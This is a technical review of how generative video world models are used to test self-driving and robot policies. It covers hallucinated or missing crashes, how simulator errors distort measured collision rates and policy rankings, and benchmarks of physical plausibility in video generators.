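# Physical Implausibility and Missing Rare Events in World Models Used to Test Cars and Robots

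## What generative world models are and how they are used for testing

A generative world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors of a car or robot will record after the machine takes a given action. The prediction is usually video, sometimes with other sensor data such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Developers use these models to test policies, which are systems that turn observations into actions, such as a driving planner or the controller of a robot arm. They connect the policy to the model and watch how the policy behaves in the generated video, instead of running it on a road or a factory floor.

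Learning an environment from data and then acting inside the learned copy goes back to 2018 work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Some later models predict only a compact internal state or an abstract summary of the scene, while others generate video. The video models matter most for testing because a policy that steers or grasps from camera images needs images as input.

Real-world trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. Somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt by a robot arm. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) notes that staging a scene to test a robot's safety around sharp objects or broken glass can endanger the robot and people nearby. On the road, the most important situations are also the rarest. Waymo (2026) announced one response in February, the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google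 DeepMind's general-purpose interactive model, Genie 3, to produce camera and lidar data for Waymo's driverless cars. Engineers control it with driving inputs, scene layouts or plain-language prompts. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

### How a model generates a rollout

In *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues describe a driving model from the company Wayve whose steps are typical of such models. First, an encoder compresses recent camera frames into latents, arrays of numbers that keep the content of the picture and discard most of the pixel detail. It reduces 24 frames of 448 by 960 pixels, about 31 million colour values, to about 81,000 numbers.

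The model then takes in the action. For a car, this is the motion of the ego vehicle, which the policy drives and whose cameras define the view. GAIA-2 receives this motion as a speed and a path curvature at each time step. It can also take in the weather, the road layout and 3D boxes that mark the other road users, called agents. For a robot, the action is a series of arm and gripper positions.

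GAIA-2 then generates the coming moments with flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind most image generators. The latents for those moments start as pure random noise, and the network removes the noise in 50 steps, guided at each step by the past latents and the action. To train the network, the developers mix the latents x of a real future with random noise ε to get τx + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all signal), and have it predict the difference x − ε. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction and has no term for mass, friction or contact. The network learns regularities of motion only so far as they help it reproduce recorded clips. For this reason, *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers, classes such models as samplers of likely visual patterns, not solvers of physical equations.

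Another approach treats video much like text. The encoder rounds each latent to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, turning a frame into a string of discrete tokens, and a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, predicts the tokens that follow. GAIA-1 used discrete latents, but Russell and colleagues switched to continuous ones in its successor, GAIA-2, for smoother motion and sharper reconstruction.

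Finally, a decoder turns the new latents back into frames. The latents also join the model's context, the oldest ones drop out, and the cycle starts again. GAIA-2 keeps three latents in its context, which cover roughly a second of driving. One complete run of this kind is a rollout. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, write its probability as a product over frames:

p(x₁, …, x_N | x₀, a₁, …, a_N) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

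Here x₀ is the real starting image, each later x is a generated frame, and each a is an action. After generating the first frame, the model conditions on its own output, so a mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Since every factor is a probability distribution, two rollouts with the same starting image and actions can end differently.

### The testing loop

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a full driving test. The policy, a driving model named Alpamayo, proposes a trajectory. A simulator, AlpaSim, moves the ego vehicle along it and updates the scene. The system then draws a schematic view of the scene, with lane lines and boxes for the agents. OmniDreams turns the schematic into camera frames, 8 at a time for one camera or 16 at a time for four, and the policy plans again from those frames. In one comparison, each run lasted 20 seconds and the policies replanned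 every 533 milliseconds, or nearly forty times per run. The evaluators then counted collisions and departures from the road. The trajectories stay fixed within each chunk of frames, so the policy cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends.

In this arrangement, the generative model supplies the appearance of the scene, while the paths of other agents come from recordings or a traffic simulator. Other driving models receive only a starting image and the ego trajectory, so they must also generate the behaviour of the other agents. If a pedestrian fails to step into the road, the fault therefore lies with the traffic input in the first case and with the video model in the second.

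Robot tests follow the same pattern. In *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), only the first observation comes from the real world. The policy issues a short series of commands, and the model returns the resulting views from several cameras together with the robot's joint positions, which many policies need as much as the images. This repeats until the episode ends.

A person or a model must then decide whether the robot succeeded. The Gemini Robotics Team had people watch 8-second episodes and mark each as a success or a failure. Jeon and colleagues used a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge and found that pass-or-fail scoring penalizes the policy when an error in the world model makes the object disappear from the robot's grip. Their judge instead awards 0 to 5 points for progress and checks for such errors in the wrist camera view, where they show most clearly.

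All these tests are closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what the simulator shows it next, which does not happen in an open-loop test. Jeon and colleagues also ran an open-loop test, in which they fed recorded action sequences from 256 robot runs into the model and compared the resulting 20-second videos with the real footage. That comparison is possible because the actions are the same in both. Once a policy chooses its own actions, the run diverges from the recording and no matching footage exists. A good open-loop score is therefore weak evidence that a model is suitable for closed-loop tests. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which tests a robot world model in both ways, notes that small errors in the visual state or in contact can compound in closed loop until they change the result of the task. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, likewise warn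 that better visual fidelity or open-loop accuracy does not necessarily make closed-loop driving safer.

### How this differs from other simulators

The simplest alternative is to replay a log. The policy receives sensor data that a car recorded on an earlier drive, and engineers compare the policy's plan with what the human driver did. Every frame is real, but the recording doesn't respond to the policy's decisions, so if the policy brakes where the human didn't, the following frames still show the car driving on.

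Some simulators, such as Waymax and PufferDrive, do not generate images. They move agents around a map as simple shapes and give the policy the agents' positions. They are fast enough to run enormous numbers of trials, but they cannot test whether a policy would detect a cyclist in the rain.

Hand-built simulators such as CARLA produce images of streets and vehicles modelled by artists, and a physics engine computes motion from explicit equations. Each car has a position, a speed and a boundary, so the software can calculate whether it has hit something. Building these simulators takes labour and requires simplification. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Video World Models* that preparing objects for physics engines is expensive and that the engines have trouble with deformable things such as cloth.

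Reconstructions fall between hand-built and generated worlds. They turn footage of a real street into a 3D scene that a virtual camera can move through. They are faithful near the original car's path but degrade farther from it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compared its model with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction system, and found the two about equally realistic close to the recorded route. Farther out, NuRec's image quality fell sharply, while the generated video's quality fell much less.

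Generative models are not limited to the recorded route and need no artists, but they usually lack an explicit record of where objects are. Of the 163 papers in the survey by Wang, Deng and colleagues that built a world model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. With most of the others, a tester has to infer from the pixels whether the car hit the pedestrian.

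### Types of failure

Researchers use the word hallucination for a fluent prediction that departs from what the real world would have done. The main types are these:

- Agents vanish or multiply. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two driving models, Vista and GEM, the scene just before a real side collision with a van. In Vista's video the van vanished. Duplication turned up in *VGI-Bench* (2026), a general test of video generators, where a second car appeared partway through a drive around a maze. The effect can be gradual too: *Extended Field of View Analysis for VideoGAN-based Trajectory Generation* (2026) found almost no vehicles appearing from nowhere, merging or splitting in its generated traffic, but in long scenes some slowly faded away at red lights.
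- Motion or contact is physically impossible. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) describes a hammer that strikes a nail again and again without driving it in. In driving scenes, *WorldLens* (2025) reports vehicles, buildings and road structures that pass through one another.
- The video disregards the action. In the van scene, GEM brought the ego vehicle to a stop although the trajectory it had received led into the collision. A subtler case comes from *What-If World* (2026), a benchmark of cause and effect. The ego vehicle was supposed to accelerate towards a bus, and the bus did grow larger in the picture, but only because the bus itself had slowed down.
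- The rollout drifts, moving further from realistic or correct states as it lengthens. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* measured this with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistics of generated and real clips and is lower when they are more alike. The score of its best version rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five of a 20-second run.
- A dangerous or failed outcome goes missing. The example of Wang, Yan and colleagues is a gripper that misses an object, after which the video shows the object rising with the gripper as if the grasp had worked. In driving, the missing event is typically a crash, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* traces the omission to training data in which nearly every risky encounter ended safely.

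The types overlap. When the van vanishes, the video is missing both an agent and a crash. But a crash can also be missing from a video in which every frame looks right and every object persists, and a check for visible glitches will not detect that.

### Realism, plausibility and outcome accuracy

Visual realism is how closely generated frames resemble real footage. Physical plausibility is the extent to which the motion and events in the video could occur under real physics. Outcome accuracy means that a rollout ends as the real situation would have ended, and that over many rollouts each ending occurs as often as it does in reality.

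A rear-end collision from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* shows how the three differ. In the real recording, the ego vehicle closes on the car ahead and hits it. In Vista's version the car ahead keeps pace with the ego vehicle, and in GEM's it accelerates away. Both outcomes are wrong, but cars do both every day, so neither is physically suspect, and a viewer without the original recording would have no reason to object. Conversely, a simulator that draws agents as plain rectangles has no visual realism but may still give sound collision rates.

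Measures of video quality can also diverge, so a single score can hide part of a change. When NVIDIA's engineers replaced the decoder of OmniDreams with a faster one, the FVD, which measures how much generated video differs from real footage, nearly doubled from 24.8 to 45.4. The score of an off-the-shelf vehicle detector run on the generated video fell only from 0.400 to 0.376, which means the vehicles were still almost as easy to locate.

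Testers need a world model to reproduce both how often crashes happen, which is easy to overlook, and which situations lead to them. Suppose that 2 of 100 approaches to a junction end in a crash. A model that never generates a crash gets 98 of the 100 outcomes right but is useless for measuring risk. A model that generates two crashes in the wrong approaches matches the overall rate but misleads engineers about which situations are dangerous.

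Comparing policies requires less accuracy than predicting their success rates, since a simulator can rank policies correctly even when its absolute numbers are off. For eight versions of a robot policy, the Gemini Robotics Team found that simulated success rates ranked the versions correctly but were lower than the real ones. *GigaWorld-1* instead reports that video models tend to overestimate success when a task can fail through poor contact.

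## How simulator errors change a safety verdict

A driving test in a world model usually counts the simulated encounters in which the ego vehicle hits something. The model can distort that count by showing a safe outcome where a real car would have crashed, or a crash where a real car would have passed safely. Whether the policy looks safer or more dangerous than it is depends on how often each error occurs and how rare real crashes are.

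### The measured collision rate

Let p be the policy's true collision rate, the share of encounters that would end in a collision on a real road. Let r be the collision recall, the share of those encounters for which the model also generates a collision. Let f be the false collision rate, the share of encounters that would be safe on a real road but for which the model generates a collision. If a person or a VLM judge labels the videos, labelling mistakes also affect r and f.

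Real crashes that the model reproduces make up p·r of all encounters, and false ones make up (1 − p)·f. The measured rate m is their sum:

m = p·r + (1 − p)·f

The policy looks safer than it is when m is below p, which rearranges to

f < p(1 − r)/(1 − p)

A model makes a policy look too safe only when its false crashes are fewer than the crashes it misses. Safe encounters vastly outnumber crashes, so even a tiny false-crash rate f can produce more false crashes than missed ones. A model that misses most crashes can still make a policy look too dangerous.

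An invented example shows how easily the bias changes direction. Two policies each face 10,000 encounters. In reality, policy A would collide in 20 of them and policy B in 60. The model's recall is 0.10 for both.

| False collision rate f | Collisions reported for A (really 20) | Collisions reported for B (really 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.003 | 32 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 102 | 105 |

With no false collisions, both policies look ten times safer than they are. At f = 0.01, both look more dangerous than they are, and the threefold difference between them almost disappears. In the middle row, the simulator overstates A's danger and understates B's, because the value of f above which it overstates danger is about 0.0018 for A and 0.0054 for B.

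*SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing driving systems in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, treats missed failures as more critical than spurious ones, because a spurious failure in the low-fidelity simulator only wastes search effort. That is reasonable when engineers are looking for individual hazards, but false collisions can do more harm when they are comparing policies.

### Why policies look more alike

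The formula can be rewritten as m = f + (r − f)p, which is a straight line with slope r − f. A perfect simulator has a slope of 1, and any other simulator shrinks the gap between two policies by a factor equal to its slope. In the last row of the table the slope is 0.09, so a difference of 40 real collisions becomes a difference of 3.6 simulated ones. Counts near 100 vary by about 10 by chance, so a single test would probably not detect the difference.

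With no false collisions (f = 0), the gap also shrinks from 40 to 4, but B still has three times as many collisions as A. False collisions add about 100 to both counts, which brings that ratio close to 1.

The same arithmetic applies to vaccine studies when a test misclassifies who was infected. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, missed infections barely affected the estimate of vaccine effectiveness as long as the test produced no false positives and missed infections equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, the vaccine always looked less effective than it was.

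When r equals f, the line is flat and the simulated rate carries no information about the true one. When r is lower than f, the safer policy gets the worse score. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a case close to this in a robot model that predicts whether an action will succeed. On one set of tasks, the model predicted failure for 97.5% of real failures and 99.7% of real successes.

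Engineers who know r and f can in principle undo the distortion. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the correction that epidemiologists use, which in the notation here is

p = (m − f)/(r − f)

When events are rare, a small error in f can change the corrected count a lot. Policy A has 102 reported collisions and a true f of 0.01. An engineer who estimates f at 0.0095 gets a corrected count of about 75 instead of 20, and one who estimates it at 0.0105 gets a negative number. The correction also needs values of r and f that apply to the policy under test.

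### When the errors depend on the policy

A weak policy's mistakes lead to states that rarely appear in the training recordings, which mostly show careful drivers or successful robot demonstrations. The model's predictions are less reliable in those states, so r and f can differ between policies.

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy at several stages of training, both in world models and in a conventional physics simulator that served as the reference. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker stages, so the stages appeared closer in performance than they did in the reference simulator.

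In a second experiment, they kept the policy fixed and moved the bowl that the robot had to pick up. At familiar positions, the policy succeeded in 68% of reference runs, and the uncorrected world model estimated 60%. At positions outside the model's training range, every reference run failed, but the model estimated a 36% success rate. Each condition had only 25 runs, so the first gap is two runs and may be due to chance. The second is nine runs, so the model's recall of failures at those positions was only 64%. A value of r or f that engineers measure in familiar conditions may therefore not hold elsewhere.

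A model that misses a larger share of one policy's crashes than another's can rank the two in the wrong order. In the invented example, policy B has three times as many real crashes as policy A. If the model produces no false collisions (f = 0), it might reproduce 40% of A's crashes because they happen in ordinary traffic, but only 10% of B's because they follow strange manoeuvres. The test would then report 8 collisions for A and 6 for B, making B look safer. With f = 0, this reversal happens whenever A's recall is more than three times B's.

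When false collisions dominate the count, a much smaller difference is enough. If recall is 0.10 for both policies but f is 0.0104 for A and 0.0100 for B, the test reports about 106 collisions for A and 105 for B. A policy that passes close to other cars without touching them might well trigger a few more false collisions than one that keeps its distance, and the ranking would then reflect driving style more than crash risk.

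### How errors compound over a rollout

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies by reward, has a body of theory on how far a simulated score can differ from the real one. Its basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. The lemma assumes that the world is a series of states, that each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the model's error at every step has a known limit, δ. This limit is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, whatever the current state.

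Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the real and simulated state distributions overlap. The distributions start out identical, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ.

In a run of 40 steps, about the number of times the policies replanned in NVIDIA's 20-second driving tests, an error of δ = 0.001 per step leaves an overlap of at least 0.999⁴⁰, or 0.961. If the state records whether a collision has happened, the simulated collision rate can be wrong by at most 3.9 percentage points. That bound is about twenty times Policy A's true rate of 0.2%, so it is too loose to be useful.

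Lobel and Parr's bound is loose, but they prove that it is the best possible by constructing a two-state world that reaches it. In driving terms, the real car could crash with probability 0.001 at every step while the simulated car never crashes. The model is then 99.9% right at each step, but after 40 steps 3.9% of the real runs have ended in a crash.

Researchers usually state the lemma for total reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, the effective length of a run is 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the rewards themselves are correct, the original lemma limits the difference between real and simulated totals to

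γδ/(1 − γ)²

so doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. For large errors the formula overshoots. With an effective horizon of 40 steps and δ = 0.05, it allows an error of 78 although the total reward cannot exceed 40. Lobel and Parr's version gives 26.4. Since no proof can tighten that version further under the same assumptions, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to get right.

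Testers cannot measure δ, because it is a maximum over every possible state, including unrecorded ones. They can measure an average error on recorded data, but that leaves a second source of error, the difference between the policy under test and the policy that collected the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates this source of error from the model's own bias.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combine the two in a bound for model-based policy optimisation, in which a policy learns partly from a model's predictions. Let e be the model's error averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy reaches, at whichever time step that average is highest. Let d be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the two policies, and R the maximum reward per step. Then

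real return ≥ simulated return − [2γR(e + 2d)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rd/(1 − γ)]

With an effective horizon of 40 steps, R = 1, e = 0.001 and identical policies (d = 0), the real return can fall short of the simulated one by at most 3.1 out of 40. If d is only 0.01, the limit rises to 67, which exceeds the maximum possible return and makes the bound uninformative. Two deterministic planners that choose different actions in even one state have d = 1. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. In their experiments, the error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

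A model with a small average error can miss every crash, even when the policy being tested is the one that collected the data. Suppose policy A collected the data, and its 20 crashes in 10,000 encounters are spread evenly over the 40 steps. Suppose also that the model is perfect except that it replaces every crash with a safe continuation. Its collision recall is zero, but at each step it is wrong about only one transition in 20,000, so e = 0.00005. Over 40 steps, an error of that size allows the model's collision rate to be off by up to 40 × 0.00005 = 0.002, which is the entire true rate. To rule out such a model by its average error, a tester would have to show that e is below 0.00005.

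A video model's loss is a poor measure of the simulator errors that can change a safety verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual training loss weighs every part of the picture equally, so the small region where contact decides the outcome has little influence on it. In their example, errors in contact, grasp and placement changed the pixel loss only slightly.

The bounds also cover only the size of an error, whereas a tester needs to know what the model gets wrong. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) varied the friction under a simulated two-legged walker. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the policy's reward in the physics simulator from about 650 to about 200. Rollouts from DreamerV3, a learned world model, showed no significant response to friction on the paper's measure of how motion changes from step to step. A driving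 model with an equivalent fault would predict that cars move on icy roads as they do on dry ones. However, the evidence comes from one simple walker, and the model saw only five observations before it began predicting, which may have been too few to reveal that the ground was slippery.

### Choosing policies by simulated score

Developers often use the simulator to decide which policy to keep, and choosing this way makes the errors worse. In another invented case, fifty candidate policies each have a true rate of 60 collisions in 10,000 encounters, but their driving styles differ, so the model's recall ranges from 0.05 to 0.15. With no false collisions, the simulated counts range from 3 to 9. A developer who picks the policy with the lowest count picks the one whose crashes the model is worst at reproducing. Running that policy again in the same model gives another low count, because the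 error is systematic.

Training a policy inside the model is a more powerful form of selection, since each update moves the policy towards whatever scores well. *WoVR* (2026), a system for training robot policies in a world model, addresses cases where early errors build up until a failed attempt appears to succeed. If the learning algorithm treats this result as a real success, it rewards the actions that led to it.

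*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Its central theorem is that every imperfect model is exploitable when the set of policies includes a continuous range, unless the model ranks all the policies correctly or either the real or the simulated score is the same for every policy. The proof shows that unless the two scores improve in the same directions everywhere, some small adjustment to a policy raises one and lowers the other.

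The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions, and it does not show that the reversal is large or that training will find it. The paper therefore also derives a condition that excludes large reversals. Real and simulated scores cannot disagree about a ranking by more than ε each if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

For an effective horizon of 40 steps and δ = 0.001, this condition excludes reversals larger than 1.6 points of reward out of 40. Policies A and B differ by only 0.16 points, even if every collision forfeits the whole reward, so the condition does not rule out a reversal between them.

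Experiments are more encouraging than the theorem when rollouts are short. Janner and colleagues started rollouts from real recorded states and ran them for 1 to 25 steps. For a policy they trained this way on a simulated hopping robot, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans over a short horizon and replans at every step, shows only small gaps between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum.

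Both used far simpler tasks than driving from video. A safety test also has to run until the crash happens or is avoided, so short rollouts help only if they begin close to the danger. *WoVR* does this for robots by starting some rollouts near the decisive moments of a task.

A flawed model can still produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues trained robot policies for four tasks inside a world model whose physics they had not yet corrected, and success on the real robot rose from 31% to 39%. That gain is evidence about the training method, but it does not show that the new policy's score inside the same model is a reliable estimate of how often the policy will fail.

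## Controlled tests of collisions, contact and rigid-body motion

Real footage is a poor standard for judging simulated motion because it does not record the exact positions, masses and forces of the objects. A physics simulator provides all of these, so researchers simulate a simple event, such as two balls colliding, show a video model the start, and compare the model's continuation with the simulator's. The scenes contain balls, ramps and fruit instead of traffic, so they test the general approach of learning motion from video more than any particular driving simulator.

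### Motion inside and outside the training range

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test, trained diffusion models from scratch on videos from a 2D simulator, so the researchers knew everything the models had seen. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, a ball falling in an arc, or two balls colliding head-on without losing energy. The model received three opening frames, enough to determine each ball's speed, and had to generate the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers then located the balls by colour and measured how much their velocities differed from the correct ones.

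For speeds and sizes within the training range, the motion was almost perfect. On the constant-speed task, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, of which the measuring method alone accounted for 0.010. Outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

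After further experiments, Kang and colleagues concluded that this happens because the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. When the training balls all moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, the model tended to speed up slower balls. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. Similarity depended most on colour, then on size and velocity, and least on shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases.

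The models coped fairly well with gaps inside the range of the training data. In the collision task, the researchers removed whole blocks of speed combinations from the training set. The models still predicted those collisions accurately if the remaining data surrounded the gap, and made large errors only beyond the outer edge of the data. In the constant-speed task, however, a wide gap in the middle of the data caused errors, which shrank as the gap narrowed.

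Later work has mostly confirmed these limits, but it also suggests that the models may learn some physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, a 2026 study of video diffusion models, found a signal of physical plausibility in the models' internal states even when the generated video broke the relevant physical law. A physically wrong video is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, although a tester has only the video to judge by.

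### Measuring motion in three dimensions

Coloured balls on a plain background are easy to measure. Jain and Wu (2026), in *RIGIDBENCH*, moved the comparison to photorealistic 3D scenes with everyday objects such as tomatoes and drinks cans. They set five tasks:

- An object drops onto a surface.
- A bouncy object drops and rebounds.
- Two objects roll down facing ramps and collide.
- An object rolls down a ramp into a row of three others.
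- An object falls onto a cluster of three others.

A physics engine computes two seconds of motion, or 49 frames. The video model receives only the first frame and a short description, and must generate the remaining frames. All eight models were tested on the same 100 examples, 20 per task.

Recovering 3D motion from a generated video takes several steps. One neural network follows the outline of each object, another tracks 20 points on it, and a third estimates relative depth. The evaluators rescale the estimated depth to fit the simulator's, using one scale and one offset for the whole clip. They then use the known camera position to place the tracked points in 3D and take a median position for each object. The score is

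3D path error = √(mean squared distance from the correct position) / mean distance from start to finish in the simulator

A score of 1 means the typical position error is as large as the distance the objects should have moved. The table also lists the path error in the 2D image and SSIM, which measures how closely whole frames match in brightness, contrast and structure.

| Model | SSIM (higher is better) | Path error in the image (share of picture height) | 3D path error |
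|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 0.925 | 0.200 | 2.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.186 | 2.76 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.909 | 0.282 | 2.84 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.902 | 0.204 | 2.63 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.901 | 0.189 | 2.30 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.879 | 0.203 | 2.47 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.735 | 0.188 | 2.02 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.722 | 0.187 | 1.98 |

Models with higher SSIM had larger 3D errors, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the two Seedance versions, the correlation among the other six models is only about 0.5. The results show that SSIM is a bad way to choose a simulator, but they don't show that realistic frames come at the expense of correct motion. SSIM is probably a poor guide because the moving objects fill a small part of the picture, so a model that keeps the background fixed scores well wherever the objects go.

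The 3D errors also need caution. Kling had the smallest path error in the image but the second-largest in 3D. In the free-fall task, the object starts 0.5 to 0.7 metres above the surface, and scores between 3.8 and 5.7 imply that it was typically about 2 to 4 metres out of place. Errors that large are probably mostly in depth, and some may come from the depth-estimation network rather than the video model. Jain and Wu list tracking and depth errors among the benchmark's limitations. They also note that the first frame does not reveal every physical property, so a video can differ from the reference and still be physically possible.

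All eight models had their largest 3D error in free fall and their smallest when an object rolled into a row of others. The smaller error does not show that collisions are easy to model, because a mistake early in a fall shifts every later position, while a collision affects a shorter part of the clip. A ball that stops just short of the row it should have hit has a small path error, even though the collision never happens.

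Jain and Wu also examined the internal activity of Wan 2.2, one of the models they tested. A linear readout recovered each object's position and whether it was touching something, but recovered velocity only weakly. When they removed the position information, the model became much worse at denoising, so it uses that information to generate video. The weak velocity signal may help explain the poor trajectories, since predicting where a moving object goes next requires its velocity as well as its position.

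### Changing the scene, the description or the number of laws

A model might handle an event from one angle and fail from another. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests for this by rendering collisions, falls from an edge and objects passing behind others, then varying the camera viewpoint, the surroundings, and the type and appearance of the objects. The researchers simulated three possible outcomes for each scene and compared the generated video with the closest one, which reduces the penalty for a different but valid outcome. To pass, a video had to keep every object in view and meet thresholds for background, motion, appearance, shape and physical plausibility. They set these thresholds from human ratings and used a VLM judge to score plausibility.

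The best model, MiniMax-H3, passed 36% of the time. Cosmos3-Super passed 30% of the time when it received five opening frames, which reveal speed and direction, and 19% with a single frame. Videos could fail for visual faults as well as physical ones. Cosmos3-Super rarely failed on plausibility, but the appearance of its objects changed too much in about half of the fall and collision videos. On falls, Wan 2.2 had the most stable backgrounds and the closest match in motion, but its plausibility score was below the threshold.

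Moving the camera caused large changes in quality for every model, even though the physical event stayed the same. If driving models share this weakness, their accuracy could drop when a policy swerves and sees the road from an unusual angle.

Other properties are not visible in the starting frame. *PHYSICSLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 30 robot scenes, pairing each scene's starting frame with different descriptions of an object's mass or elasticity, the condition of a surface, or the thickness of a liquid. The tea in a pot, for example, was described as either ordinary or as thick as molasses. There was no simulated reference motion, so people rated whether each video was plausible and whether it reflected the stated property.

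Four models produced 119 usable videos with a hidden property. Raters found 47 of them mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of those 47 ignored the property. One model, MAGI, produced 21 of the 34, partly because its robots often barely moved and so did little that could look wrong. Among the other three models' plausible videos, 13 of 26 ignored the property. In all four models' videos of thick tea, the tea poured plausibly but not like molasses. In Wan 2.2's video of another scene, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed in place, but the robot's hand passed through it. Milkey and colleagues generated only one video per model and prompt, so chance may explain individual failures.

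Adding text did not fix the errors in the 2D collision tests either. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, the project page for the work by Kang's team, reports that describing the starting state in words increased the error outside the training range. An engineer who adds "icy road" to a prompt therefore cannot assume that the simulated car will take longer to stop.

*Apple-π* (2026) tests whether video models can use exact physical values. Its 400 cases from classical mechanics include 243 simulations and 157 real recordings. Labels on the first frame give quantities such as mass, speed and slope. The model must read the labels, identify the objects, choose the right formula, predict the scene at a given moment and generate the full motion. On a scale from 0 to 1, Seedance 2.0, the best of five video models, averaged 0.473 across these tasks but 0.315 on generating the full motion.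 The other four scored between 0.149 and 0.201 on that task.

Some cases combine several laws, such as a slide down a ramp followed by flight through the air. Any error in the speed at the bottom of the ramp carries over into the flight. Seedance scored 0.389 on these cases and between 0.450 and 0.510 on the three groups of single-law cases. But VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan with extra training on reasoning tasks, did slightly better on combined cases than on gravity or momentum alone. The scores also depend on reading labels and choosing formulas, so they do not isolate the difficulty of moving from one law to the next.

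### Rollouts that do not respond to friction

The friction experiment by Schäfer and colleagues tests a hidden property with numbers instead of words. They distinguish kinematic prediction, which continues an object's current motion, from dynamic prediction, which accounts for the forces that change it. They take the height z and vertical speed v of the simulated walker's body, and calculate where it would be 25 milliseconds later if its speed stayed the same:

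kin(z, v) = (z + 0.025v, v)

The kinematic-consistency error is the average squared gap between this guess and the next state x in the rollout:

E = (1/T) Σ ‖xₜ₊₁ − kin(xₜ)‖²

A low value of E is not necessarily good. A model that always continued at constant speed would score zero, even though the body's speed changes repeatedly in real walking. The important test is whether E changes when the physical conditions change.

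The researchers trained the world model DreamerV3 and a walking policy at normal friction. They then set friction to 13 levels between 0.1 and 1.7 times normal. At each level, they ran the policy 20 times in the physics simulator. They also gave the world model the first five observations from runs at that level and had it predict the rest of a 64-step (1.6-second) rollout. For each set of rollouts, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of E against the logarithm of friction.

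In the physics simulator, the slope was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.14), so a tenfold cut in friction raised E by about two thirds. In the imagined rollouts, the slope was −0.009 (−0.096 to 0.082), which is indistinguishable from no response. Two more training runs gave the same result. But the policy's real reward fell below half its normal level once friction reached 0.2. The world model did respond when the researchers added noise to the joint readings.

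A model trained only at normal friction can't learn what changing friction does, so Schäfer and colleagues trained another across the full range of friction. Its imagined rollouts still showed no detectable response to friction. But the policy trained with this model adapted, and its reward did not collapse anywhere in the range. The slope in the physics simulator shrank to −0.114, and its difference from the world model's slope of −0.026 was no longer statistically clear.

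The experiment tested only one simple walker and one family of world models, which worked from joint measurements instead of video. The five observations span 125 milliseconds, less than one cycle of the walker's gait. A driving model that had already received one second of observations of a skidding car would have far more evidence of ice.

### Why contact is hard to learn

Between contacts, objects usually move smoothly, so their recent motion is a good guide to their next positions. At impact, velocity can change in a few milliseconds, while frames at 24 per second are 42 milliseconds apart. *PhysRVG* (2026), a method for training video models, finds collisions by looking for sudden jumps in acceleration. In the friction experiment, E spiked in the physics simulator at contact events such as footfalls, and the timing of these spikes shifted with friction. The imagined rollouts had no such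 spikes after their first steps.

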